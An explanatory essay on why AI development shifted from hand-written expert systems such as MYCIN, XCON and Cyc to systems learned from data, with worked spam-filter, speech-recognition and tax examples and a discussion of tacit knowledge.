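# The shift from knowledge-encoded to learned AI systems since the 2010s, and why the field made it

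## Two ways to build an AI system, and when the field changed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do things that take intelligence in people, such as recognising a face, diagnosing an illness or holding a conversation. Developers have built AI systems in two main ways. They can write down what a competent person knows, as facts, rules or strategies, and have the computer apply it, which gives a knowledge-encoded system. Or they can collect examples and run a procedure that adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs match the examples, which gives a learned system. From the 1960s to the 1980s, most work called AI went into writing knowledge down. Since the 2010s, most of it has gone into learning from examples, many of which are records of what people wrote, said or did.

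The older method belongs to a research tradition called symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. Its best-known commercial product was the expert system of the 1980s, a program that applied if-then rules taken from specialists. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), contrast this tradition with their own, in which a system learns its internal representations from data. Even on their definition, people design part of a learned system by hand, but that part is the rule for adjusting the system's parameters rather than the rules for doing the task.

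### One task, solved twice

A spam filter, for example, has to separate junk mail from the rest. A programmer can write a rule for this by hand, as simple as treating any message that contains the word "click" as spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) found that this rule alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (innocent messages wrongly flagged). He spent about six months writing software that looked for such signs, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter filters flagged more innocent mail.

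The smallest learned solution is a single trainable unit, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, present under the name logistic regression. Let the input x be 1 if a message contains "click" and 0 if it does not. The unit holds a weight w for that input and a bias b, a number it adds whatever the input. It computes:

z = w × x + b

prediction = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second formula converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so the result can serve as the probability that the message is spam.

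Before training, w and b are both 0 and the prediction for every message is 0.5. Now feed in a message that contains "click" and that a person has labelled as spam, so that the correct answer is 1. The training rule is:

change in w = learning rate × (correct label − prediction) × input

The learning rate sets the size of each step. With a rate of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.05, so the weight rises from 0 to 0.05. The bias behaves like a weight on an input that is always 1, so it also rises by 0.05, and the prediction for the same message moves from 0.5 to about 0.525. An innocent message with "click" in it would have lowered both the weight and the bias by 0.05. A message without the word leaves the weight unchanged, because its input is 0.

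After enough of these nudges, the weight and bias settle. Suppose the training mail is half spam and half innocent, and "click" appears in 79.7% of the spam and 1.2% of the innocent mail. The best-fitting weight is then about 5.8 and the best bias about −1.6, which gives a 98.5% chance of spam for a message with the word and 17% for a message without it. The unit has learned roughly the programmer's rule, plus a measure of how far to trust it. The gain is small for one word but large for thousands of inputs, one for each word in the mail, because the same procedure sets all the weights and nobody has to think of which words to look for.

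Graham's own learned filter used different arithmetic. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 innocent messages and turned the counts into probabilities. For each new message, it combined the probabilities of the fifteen words that most strongly indicated spam or innocent mail. One of the best indicators of spam was "ff0000", the web code for bright red. The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no innocent mail.

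These figures come from one man's mailbox. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000), by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, compared both methods on a shared set of 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam. The hand-written patterns in Outlook 2000, a widely used mail program, caught 53.0% of the spam, and 87.9% of the messages they flagged were spam. A learned word-probability filter caught 82.4%, and 99.0% of the messages it flagged were spam. When the researchers counted blocking an innocent message as nine times as bad as missing a spam, Outlook's patterns did worse than no filter at all. When they counted it as 999 times as bad, one of the learned filters also did worse than no filter.

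The comparison somewhat favours the learned filter, because all the legitimate mail came from one mailing list for linguists and the filter trained on messages from that same list, while Outlook's patterns had to work for everybody. Still, adapting the learned filter to a new mailbox takes only more labelled mail, whereas somebody has to retune Outlook's patterns by hand.

Programmers also mixed the methods. SpamAssassin, another filter, ran a long list of hand-written tests on each message and added up the scores of the tests it triggered. In *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, Stern (2004) used a single trainable unit to set those scores, which took about 15 seconds where an earlier program had needed several hours. Researchers call human-chosen measurements of the input, such as these tests, hand-designed features, and for a long time most learned systems depended on them.

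### From one unit to a language model

A neural network consists of many such units, arranged in layers so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. These layers can learn features that people would otherwise have to design. Early layers pick out simple patterns in the raw input, and later ones combine these into more abstract patterns. Bengio and colleagues believe, but do not claim to have shown, that this is why deep networks do so well. Training a deep network requires working out how much each weight in the inner layers contributed to the final error. Backpropagation, which a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known, does this by carrying the error backwards from layer to layer.

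Training methods differ in where the correction comes from. In supervised learning, every input comes with its correct output, like the labelled mail above, and somebody usually has to do the labelling. Pretraining is a broad first stage of training, before any narrower one. For a language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, it usually means predicting the next piece of text, which needs no labels because the text already contains the next word. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this is also classification, with one class for every word in the vocabulary. The error is calculated as in the spam example. If the model gave the true next word a probability of 0.2, the error on that word is 0.8, and training adjusts the weights to make the word more likely in that context.

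Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the correct answers. The system tries something and receives a reward, a number rating how well it did, and training makes the choices that earned higher rewards more frequent. A reward carries only a few bits of information, as Bengio and colleagues note, so the method needs a very large number of attempts.

Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce what people did or wrote in recorded examples. Its simplest form, supervised learning on those examples, needs demonstrations but no reward, as *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) explains. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) class most language-model training, including pretraining, as imitation. They also note that the model always continues text from the dataset during training but continues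 its own text in use, so early mistakes can lead to further ones.

*Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) calls next-word prediction "arguably a form of imitative learning", then objects that a model in training has none of the social surroundings in which a child copies an adult. The contrast with children is fair, but to explain how engineers changed their methods, it is enough to say that a system imitates if its training target is human behaviour.

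"Learned" and "imitation-based" mean different things. A network that predicts the shapes of proteins from laboratory measurements has learned without copying anyone, and so has the DeepMind program that worked out winning strategies for old Atari video games. The historian Thomas Haigh observes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, that games suited this kind of work because they supply a score automatically. An expert system, on the other hand, passes on the judgement of human specialists without learning anything. The idea that engineers recorded what people did because people could not say what they knew may explain the use of imitation, but it cannot explain a program that learned from a score.

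### When the change happened

Popular accounts tend to date the shift to a single year. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (Avigad, 2025) quotes a 2023 *New York Times* history in which progress was slow until about 2012, when "a single idea shifted the entire field". That idea was the neural network. This account treats several changes as one, and Avigad, a logician who has spent his career on symbolic methods, finds it a harsh summary of half a century's research.

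| Period | What people supplied by hand | What training supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s to 1980s | Facts, rules, search strategies | Little or nothing |
| Late 1980s to 2000s | Features and the structure of the model | Probabilities and weights |
| 2010s | Network design and labels | The features as well |
| From the late 2010s | Network design and choice of text | Broad language ability, from raw text |
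| Since about 2024 | Tasks and rewards, in growing number | Strategies found by trial, on top of pretraining |

The periods overlap, and they fit some branches of the field better than others. Language research shifted early to learning from data. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, a Communications of the ACM column on the 1990s, describes a speech-recognition group at IBM that in the 1970s gave up encoding linguistic knowledge and instead estimated, from a mass of text, which words tend to follow which. Digital text was scarce, and the group's largest source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the group's system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, and in the late 1980s IBM applied the approach to translation. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules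 in mainstream research on parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammar.

None of this depended on neural networks. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which made probability central to AI research after 1988, calculated with relationships that human experts had defined rather than learned from data. Neural networks were in commercial use well before 2012. From 1996, a machine for reading bank cheques used one from Bell Labs to recognise handwritten digits.

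In computer vision, 2012 marks the end of hand-designed features. A deep network won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and, according to Bengio and colleagues, vision researchers rapidly dropped their hand-engineered methods. The popular date therefore fits vision, but language research moved from rules to data about twenty years earlier, and the shift to language models trained on raw text came several years later. Avigad dates the decisive shift to the years from 2011 to 2020, ending with the language model GPT-3.

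### What "AI" has named

Part of the confusion arises because neural networks are as old as the field, but the label "artificial intelligence" came to be associated with symbolic methods. The funding proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the name, listed "neuron nets" among its interests. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, in which a 400-pixel camera fed a layer of weights that training strengthened or weakened. Then in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with one layer of weights could recognise, and the founders of symbolic AI came to define the subject. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that by the 1980s the leading textbooks dealt only with symbolic methods. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed networks in two sentences.

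When the market for expert systems collapsed, the name "artificial intelligence" became a liability. Companies kept automating decisions with rules but called it "business logic". IBM did not consider its speech work AI, although ARPA, the American military research agency, had classified its own speech programme that way. Neural-network researchers preferred the term "machine learning". In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few accepted. Within about ten years, machine-learning researchers were calling their own work AI. The historian Haigh thinks this happened because of popular culture, since everybody knows artificial intelligence from films while "machine learning" sounds technical, but he does not test this explanation directly.

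The change of name makes the shift to learned systems look more sudden than it was. Much of the learning research done before the 2010s was not labelled "AI", so a history that counts only work with that label leaves it out.

### Four possible reasons

AI builders may have stopped writing knowledge into their systems because they could not write down enough of it. Much skill is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state. Builders of expert systems complained of a knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the difficulty and cost of turning what experts know into rules. In some areas, there may have been no theory for an expert to state.

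One possible reason for the shift to learned systems is that enough data became available. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that supporters of neural networks already had their theory and growing computer power, but had to wait for the web to fill up with pictures, text and video. Another is that compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system, became cheaper once researchers found that graphics chips made for video games could train networks. Bengio and colleagues name both the chips and the large datasets as key enablers, and because the two came at about the same time, it is hard to tell their effects apart.

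The last possibility is that funders, benchmarks and companies rewarded measured accuracy so strongly that learned systems would have won even where people could still have written the knowledge down. A benchmark is a shared task with a fixed dataset and a score, and it favours whichever method scores highest, whether or not anyone can explain how the method works. Over the same decades, AI went from mostly academic work funded by governments to mostly commercial work funded by investors.

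## What happened to systems built on written-down knowledge

From the 1970s onwards, research groups and companies spent years writing down what experts know. Some of the resulting programs did their job about as well as the experts. Most of the problems came later, when people had to keep the knowledge complete and up to date.

### MYCIN

MYCIN, a Stanford University program from the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for blood infections and, later, for meningitis. Its builders called their method knowledge engineering, a term that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits to the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. As Haigh describes it in Communications of the ACM, a knowledge engineer interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it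 and asked the specialist what to change. One of MYCIN's rules, in plain words, was:

IF the organism stains gram-positive, is round, and grows in chains, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised the method for MYCIN, and it became the standard way for rule-based systems to handle uncertainty. To apply a rule, MYCIN took the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. If the laboratory was sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure of the chains, the conclusion got 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. When a second rule supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined the two:

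combined certainty = first + second × (1 − first)

A second rule worth 0.4 would therefore raise 0.56 to about 0.74.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods had picked from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer.

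| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases where most raters accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, on only ten patients, so the result supports the claim that it matched the specialists but not that it beat them. On the second measure, it tied with the county hospital's doctors. To be safe, those doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, although one drug or none would have been enough in six of those.

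The raters rejected about a third of MYCIN's prescriptions and an even larger share of the specialists'. Experts disagreed with one another, so anyone encoding expert knowledge had to decide which experts to follow.

MYCIN never went into routine clinical use. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. In their test, a person had already examined the patient and written up the findings, which is much of a doctor's work. Senator (2026) similarly argues in *Implications for AI Research* that medical expert systems in general saved little by automating diagnosis, because it takes up so little of a doctor's job. The Stanford group did reuse MYCIN by removing its medical rules, which left EMYCIN, an empty "shell" that could take rules from other fields.

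### XCON

The best-known commercial expert system configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their VAX minicomputers from a list of about 400, and nearly every order was different. Employees had to check that each order was complete and work out how its 90 or so components fitted together. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this with ordinary programming. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University then built a rule-based program, R1, which DEC renamed XCON.

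One of its rules has eight conditions. It applies when the program is fitting circuit boards of a certain class, has chosen a board that connects terminals, has not yet given that board any panel space, and has information that a suitable slot is free, along with several details about the slot. The program then checks for panel space. It configured a whole computer in about a thousand such steps.

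The first version took about three months of work. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but handling special situations turned out to take twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, so DEC started using it. DEC expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right, but between May and December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of them. About three in five of these reports came from wrong or missing knowledge, while others were false alarms or came from errors in the order data.

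DEC kept correcting and extending the program. *R1 and Beyond* (Polit, 1984) describes this work from inside the company, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) gives the last count in this table.

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Configures simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for DEC's tests |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten to remove redundant rules |
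| December 1980 | 850 | Handles incomplete orders, special requests and room layout |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Handles all VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

By 1986, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. DEC claimed more than $40 million for XCON and a related system. Outsiders could hardly check either figure, because both estimate the cost of errors that did not happen. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at a generous $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, so XCON was probably a good investment despite the upkeep. DEC ended up as a subsidiary of Compaq. The journalist Gary Flood attributed its decline to the computer industry's move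 from the Boston area to Silicon Valley, a cause unrelated to the merits of rule-based systems.

### Why the rules became harder to maintain

McDermott got most of his knowledge by showing experts a configuration that the program had got wrong. The expert would say what it should have done and, while explaining, would often remember several related facts that had not come up before. Asking in advance worked less well. For two parts of the task, the experts swore that they had told him everything when they had not.

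This is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck in practice. Each round starts from a mistake and takes time from both a specialist and a knowledge engineer. Common situations come up in the first few dozen orders, but a rare one may not come up until a customer orders an unusual combination. Later rules therefore tend to take more work to find, and each helps with fewer orders.

Gaps in a program's knowledge did more harm because the program could not detect them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, note that the rules in systems such as MYCIN often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. The early R1, for example, had no rule about walls. It assumed an endlessly long room and laid out all the cabinets in a straight line, so it could not work out the exact length of some cables. Researchers call a program brittle when it works well within the range its designers had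 in mind but becomes unreliable at the edge of that range, usually without warning.

Rules also interfere with one another. When two rules applied at once, R1's programming language favoured the one that matched more details of the situation. A new rule for a special case could therefore stop an old general rule from running, even though nobody had changed the old rule. Any two rules could interact this way, and n rules form n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs. As the rule base grew about 25-fold, from 250 rules to 6,200, the number of pairs grew more than 600-fold, from 31,125 to about 19 million. Most pairs never applied at the same time, because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, but a maintainer had to know which ones did.

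Rules that are each correct can give wrong results when combined. Suppose two rules in a medical system each give a diagnosis a certainty of 0.7, but both depend on the same symptom. MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.91, although the second rule adds no new evidence. Wilkins and Ma's *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases* argues that correct knowledge can do harm in this kind of system even with unlimited computation. Interviewing an expert would not reveal the problem, since the expert would approve both rules.

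Fixing mistakes one at a time also leaves redundant rules behind. When McDermott's group rewrote R1 in 1980, they removed about 150 rules that a more general rule or a simpler strategy could replace. This took four months of work, and he expected to need another rewrite. Seven years later, DEC's staff were changing roughly 3,100 rules a year, or about 12 every working day. Soloway et al. report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. Polit had written in 1984 that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

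Part of the problem may have been the plain if-then format rather than the decision to write knowledge by hand. In 1980 McDermott's group added several large functions to R1 with almost no change to the existing rules. In *Configuration Expert Systems*, a 1988 study of XCON and three similar systems, Neumann concluded that a design very different from plain if-then rules suited the task better. DEC drew a similar lesson and began writing a successor in a more structured rule language.

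Any method would also have required some of this work, because DEC kept releasing new products. A learned system would have needed examples of correct configurations for each new part, and none would have existed when the part went on sale.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought programs were brittle because they had too little knowledge, and that the remedy was to write down much more of it. His own earlier programs, which looked for mathematical discoveries, had started well but stalled once they exhausted their initial rules. In 1984, at an American industry consortium called MCC, he started Cyc, a project to encode the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because readers already have it. Lenat (1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

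Lenat estimated that about 2,000 person-years of entering knowledge by hand would give Cyc enough background to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. By 1995, his team had spent a person-century and written about a million assertions, according to the abstract of his article *CYC*. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu that puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Haigh gives figures of 400 researchers and more than $500 million for the MCC years alone. Those figures probably describe the whole consortium, because MCC had about 400 employees and only a few dozen worked with Lenat.

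These totals allow a rough check on Lenat's plan. The first million assertions came at about 10,000 per person-year. The remaining 29 million took some 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. If Cyc had begun to learn by reading, output per person should have risen sharply, perhaps a hundredfold, but it rose by only about half. The comparison is loose because the two sources may not count assertions in the same way, but a hundredfold increase would still be visible.

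A private company took over Cyc in 1994 and kept developing and licensing it. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's makers thought it was ready for commercial use. Liu considers Cyc a failure because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Haigh suggests that part of the reason may be that nobody can write a single consistent knowledge base that large.

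Others judge Cyc more favorably. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment", though he says he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, does not expect anyone to use Cyc as it stands, but thinks AI still has to solve the problem Lenat worked on. In 2025 more than 50 researchers met to plan a successor, and their report, *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, proposes an open collection of knowledge modules.

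Liu's verdict seems right about the goal Lenat set himself. He got the labour he asked for and many more assertions than he first thought necessary, and the system still did not start learning on its own. But only one team ran the experiment, with one way of representing knowledge, and outsiders had little chance to examine the result, so the project is weaker evidence against the general idea of encoding common sense.

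### The IBM speech group

In the 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM worked on speech recognition, which seemed to require the kind of knowledge Lenat later tried to write down. Individual sounds are often unclear, so a listener uses the rest of the sentence to guess the word. Making sense of a sentence can take knowledge of the world, as in a standard pair of examples that students of language processing learned, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". Only somebody who knows that fruit flies exist and time flies do not can tell that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second.

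Jelinek's group replaced the knowledge with a hidden Markov model. Such a model describes a sequence that nobody can observe directly, in this case the words a speaker intends, through something that a machine can record, in this case the sound. It contains two sets of probabilities. Transition probabilities give the chance that one word follows another, and emission probabilities give the chance that a word produces a particular sound. "Markov" refers to a simplifying assumption, which is that the next state depends only on the current one and not on everything before it. To transcribe a recording, the program looks for the words that make this product as large as possible:

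P(words) × P(sound given words)

Suppose a speaker says "the court" indistinctly, and the sound fits "caught" slightly better, with a probability of 0.5 against 0.4 for "court". In the training text, "court" follows "the" 2% of the time and "caught" follows it once in 100,000 times. These numbers are invented, but the model does the same arithmetic. "Court" scores 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, and "caught" scores 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005. The program picks "court", whose score is 1,600 times higher, and nobody had to write a rule that an article comes before a noun.

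The program calculates transition probabilities by counting. To find how often "court" follows "the", it divides the number of times "the court" occurs by the number of times "the" occurs. The group needed so much text because a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 25 million pairs, and IBM's 100 million words of legal text would supply an average of four examples of each. If the model uses the previous two words instead of one, there are 125 billion possible triples and less than one example for every thousand. The linguist Yorick Wilks called the approach "big data, small program". In his Communications of the ACM column on the 1990s, Haigh prefers this phrase to "big data" because it covers both halves of the change.

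The group's 1984 system worked, but a mainframe had to run overnight to transcribe each sentence. XCON was by then configuring real orders in DEC's factories, so a manager choosing between the two methods would have had good reason to prefer rules. The main change after that was in the prices of the resources each method needed. Computing became cheaper every year, and by the end of the 1990s ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. The specialists who maintained rules became more expensive, because the expert-system boom had made them scarce.

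IBM was also an unusual place to try this. It had entered speech recognition partly to find new uses for its mainframes, so a method that needed a lot of computing suited its business, and a lawsuit had left it with a huge collection of digital text. Jelinek used to joke that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. People repeat the joke because his method won, but the improvement could have come from dropping the linguists, from the extra data, or from both. The speech contests that DARPA (formerly ARPA) later organised allow a fairer comparison.

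### The boom and the collapse

Senator estimates that companies were spending about $1 billion a year on expert systems in 1985. Start-ups sold shells, consulting and specialised workstations for running Lisp, the language then used for most AI research. The market collapsed within about five years. The four best-known shell and consulting companies, Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and Intellicorp, no longer exist.

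Many people in the field blamed overselling. Feigenbaum had told Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing unless the government paid for a programme on the scale of the space shuttle. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built XCON) warned a conference that inflated expectations would end in disaster, and described a possible "AI winter" in which companies lost interest and funding disappeared. *Artificial intelligence* (Vayre, 2022) also treats promises as central to AI's early successes and failures. Overselling helps explain why investors left so suddenly. But buyers would not have been disappointed if the systems had been cheap to build and maintain, so this explanation depends partly on the technical one.

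Cheaper computers explain a different part of the collapse. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun overtook specialised Lisp machines, and expert-system shells became available for personal computers. This ruined the firms selling Lisp hardware, but it should have helped everyone else by making expert systems cheaper to run.

Public funding also shrank. In 1983 DARPA had started the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large programme based on the assumption that expert systems, language understanding and computer vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers were fast enough. Most of its projects disappointed. At the end of 1987 the agency gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle, and it later moved its money to high-performance numerical computing. Budget cuts under President Reagan also played a part. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson,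 2024) argues that the American government then steered the field towards tasks with measurable progress, which brought in statistical methods. The cuts hurt research, but they cannot have caused the maintenance problem, because Polit was describing it inside a private company three years before DARPA gave up the vehicle.

Haigh's comparison with relational databases, the software that companies use to store and search their records, is the most useful evidence on this question. Relational databases also began as a bold idea that many people doubted, and start-ups with university connections sold them to the same kinds of customers in the same years. They thrived, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful companies. But most buyers of expert-system shells could not develop the skills to use them, and found that a system meant to replace experts required them to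 hire new ones. Senator similarly explains, from the sellers' side, that most of the cost of an expert system lay in acquiring the knowledge, which the shells did not include.

Case histories like these are good for showing how a particular problem arose, but much less useful for judging how much each cause mattered, because disappointment, cheap hardware and budget cuts all came within a few years of each other. Famous projects are also overrepresented. XCON is famous because it succeeded, and most of the expert systems that companies bought and then abandoned left little record. Statistical projects that failed in the 1970s are just as easy to forget, which makes Jelinek's choice look more obvious than it was.

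People also kept using the method after the market for it collapsed. Rules remained in use as "business logic" and became central to network security in the 1990s, and Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products. Senator found the word "expert" in six of 30 paper titles at the main American conference on applied AI in 1989 and in one of 17 in 1995. Yet Smith (2016), in his *Engelmore Lecture*, found expert systems among the five most common technologies in all the applications the conference had featured. His count includes papers from the boom years, so it does not measure how many companies were still writing rules in 2016. Companies had less reason to report it by then, since rules had become an ordinary part of business software.

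## The argument that a missing theory favours learning

XCON's experts could usually say what the program should have done once they saw its mistake, so the knowledge acquisition bottleneck was largely a matter of time and money. But some people claim that for many tasks, experts have no rules to state, however long they are interviewed. The argument for learning based on this claim has four premises and a conclusion.

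1. People can do the task.
2. Nobody can state how they do it, at least not fully enough for a programmer to use.
3. Many examples exist of the task done well.
4. A general method can find a working procedure from such examples.
5. Therefore, engineers can build a system that does the task without having a theory of how to do it.

"Theory" here means an explicit account of how to get from the input to the right output, such as an equation, a grammar or a rulebook.

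### From Turing to Google

The idea is older than the name "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of simulating an adult's mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the mechanism would be easy to program. He assumed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

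Turing favoured learning mainly because it would save labour. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his rate sixty people would need some fifty years, provided they never threw anything away. The total, 3,000 person-years, is not far from the 2,000 that Lenat later estimated for Cyc. This argument holds even if people can state everything they know.

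Some of Turing's contemporaries held that people could not be machines, because no set of rules covers everything a person might have to do. Turing agreed that no set of rules could do this. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, for example, but a fault might turn both on at once. He then distinguished "rules of conduct", which people can follow deliberately, from "laws of behaviour", which describe what people do whether or not they know it. Laws of behaviour may exist for a task even if nobody can write rules of conduct for it. The argument for learning depends on such laws existing, because if there were no regularity in how people do a task, no method could find one in the examples.

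Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the claim about unstated knowledge its best-known form. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he pointed out that he could ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he put this as "we can know more than we can tell". He also observed that witnesses could convey a face to the police by picking out similar noses and mouths from a collection of pictures, although they could not explain how they made the match. A person who labels photographs for a learning program similarly passes on knowledge by choosing instead of explaining.

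The bicycle is a less convincing example than the face, because physicists can state what the rider cannot. A rider who leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed v stays up by steering a curve of radius r, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

tan θ = v² / (g × r)

A bicycle moving at 5 metres per second and leaning 10 degrees turns with a radius of about 14 metres. The formula for this radius would help somebody program a bicycle robot, although it does not help anyone learn to ride. So when an expert cannot explain a skill, this shows only that interviews will not produce the theory, and somebody may still get it by measurement.

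In 2014 the economist David Autor applied the idea to jobs, calling it "Polanyi's paradox". Piore's *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work* summarises Autor's position as being that generating and maintaining tacit knowledge is uniquely human, so machines would never completely replace it. Autor also described how computer scientists were trying to get round the paradox with machines that infer the unstated rules from human examples. The paradox can therefore support opposite forecasts, because a job that nobody can explain is safe from automation if programmers have to write every rule, but not if they have plenty of examples and a method that learns from them.

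In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) compared physics, where a formula as short as F = ma explains a great deal, with English, where an informal and incomplete grammar runs to more than 1,700 pages. Pereira, announcing the article on Google's research blog, urged colleagues to "stop acting as if our goal is to author extremely elegant theories". If people already do a task and leave behind large amounts of data, even if it is messy, algorithms can build good models from it.

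Halevy and colleagues' favourite cases were speech recognition and translation. Broadcasters caption their programmes, and the European Union translates its documents, because people need the results. Hardly anyone outside linguistics diagrams the grammar of sentences, so researchers who want examples of parsing have to pay specialists to make them. Halevy and colleagues concluded that translation had succeeded because the examples already existed, even though it is harder than many other language-processing tasks.

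A 1,700-page grammar contains a great deal of theory, so the problem with English is different from Polanyi's. More programmers would have solved Turing's problem, and better measurement might solve Polanyi's, as it did for the bicycle. But neither would help much if the shortest accurate description of English takes thousands of pages and the language changes while people are writing that description.

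### Faces and tax returns

Face recognition fits the argument well. People recognise faces easily but cannot explain how they do it. Someone describing a friend may mention the nose or the hair, but a program that followed the description would also pick out thousands of strangers. Examples are easy to produce, because anyone who knows the people in a photograph can write down their names.

The first three premises do not guarantee that a general method will find the procedure. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take 256^10,000 different forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. Even a billion labelled photographs cover practically none of them. Yet networks recognise people in photographs they have never processed, so pictures of faces must vary in a fairly orderly way, and the networks must suit that order.

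Turing described a case where this fails. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another number. He defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would answer next. The procedure was short, and anyone could have had as many examples as they liked, but the examples did not reveal it. Modern encryption relies on procedures of this kind.

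The premise that people can do the task matters less than it seems, because human ability is useful for producing examples, and instruments can produce them too. Nobody can look at a chain of amino acids and picture the folded protein, but a network learned to predict protein shapes from laboratory measurements.

Calculating tax is different because the law states how to do it. Take an invented tax of 20% on income between 10,000 and 50,000, and 40% on anything above that. Someone who earns 60,000 owes:

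0.2 × 40,000 + 0.4 × 10,000 = 12,000

A programmer can write this in a few lines, and it will be right for every income. Suppose a learning program trains on a million correct returns, all from people who earn between 10,000 and 50,000. The simplest formula that fits them all is 0.2 × (income − 10,000). It gives the person on 60,000 a bill of 10,000, which is 2,000 too low. Returns from richer people would fix this error. But if the tax rate changed, all the examples would be out of date, while the programmer would only have to change a number. Real returns also contain taxpayers' mistakes, which a learning program would copy.

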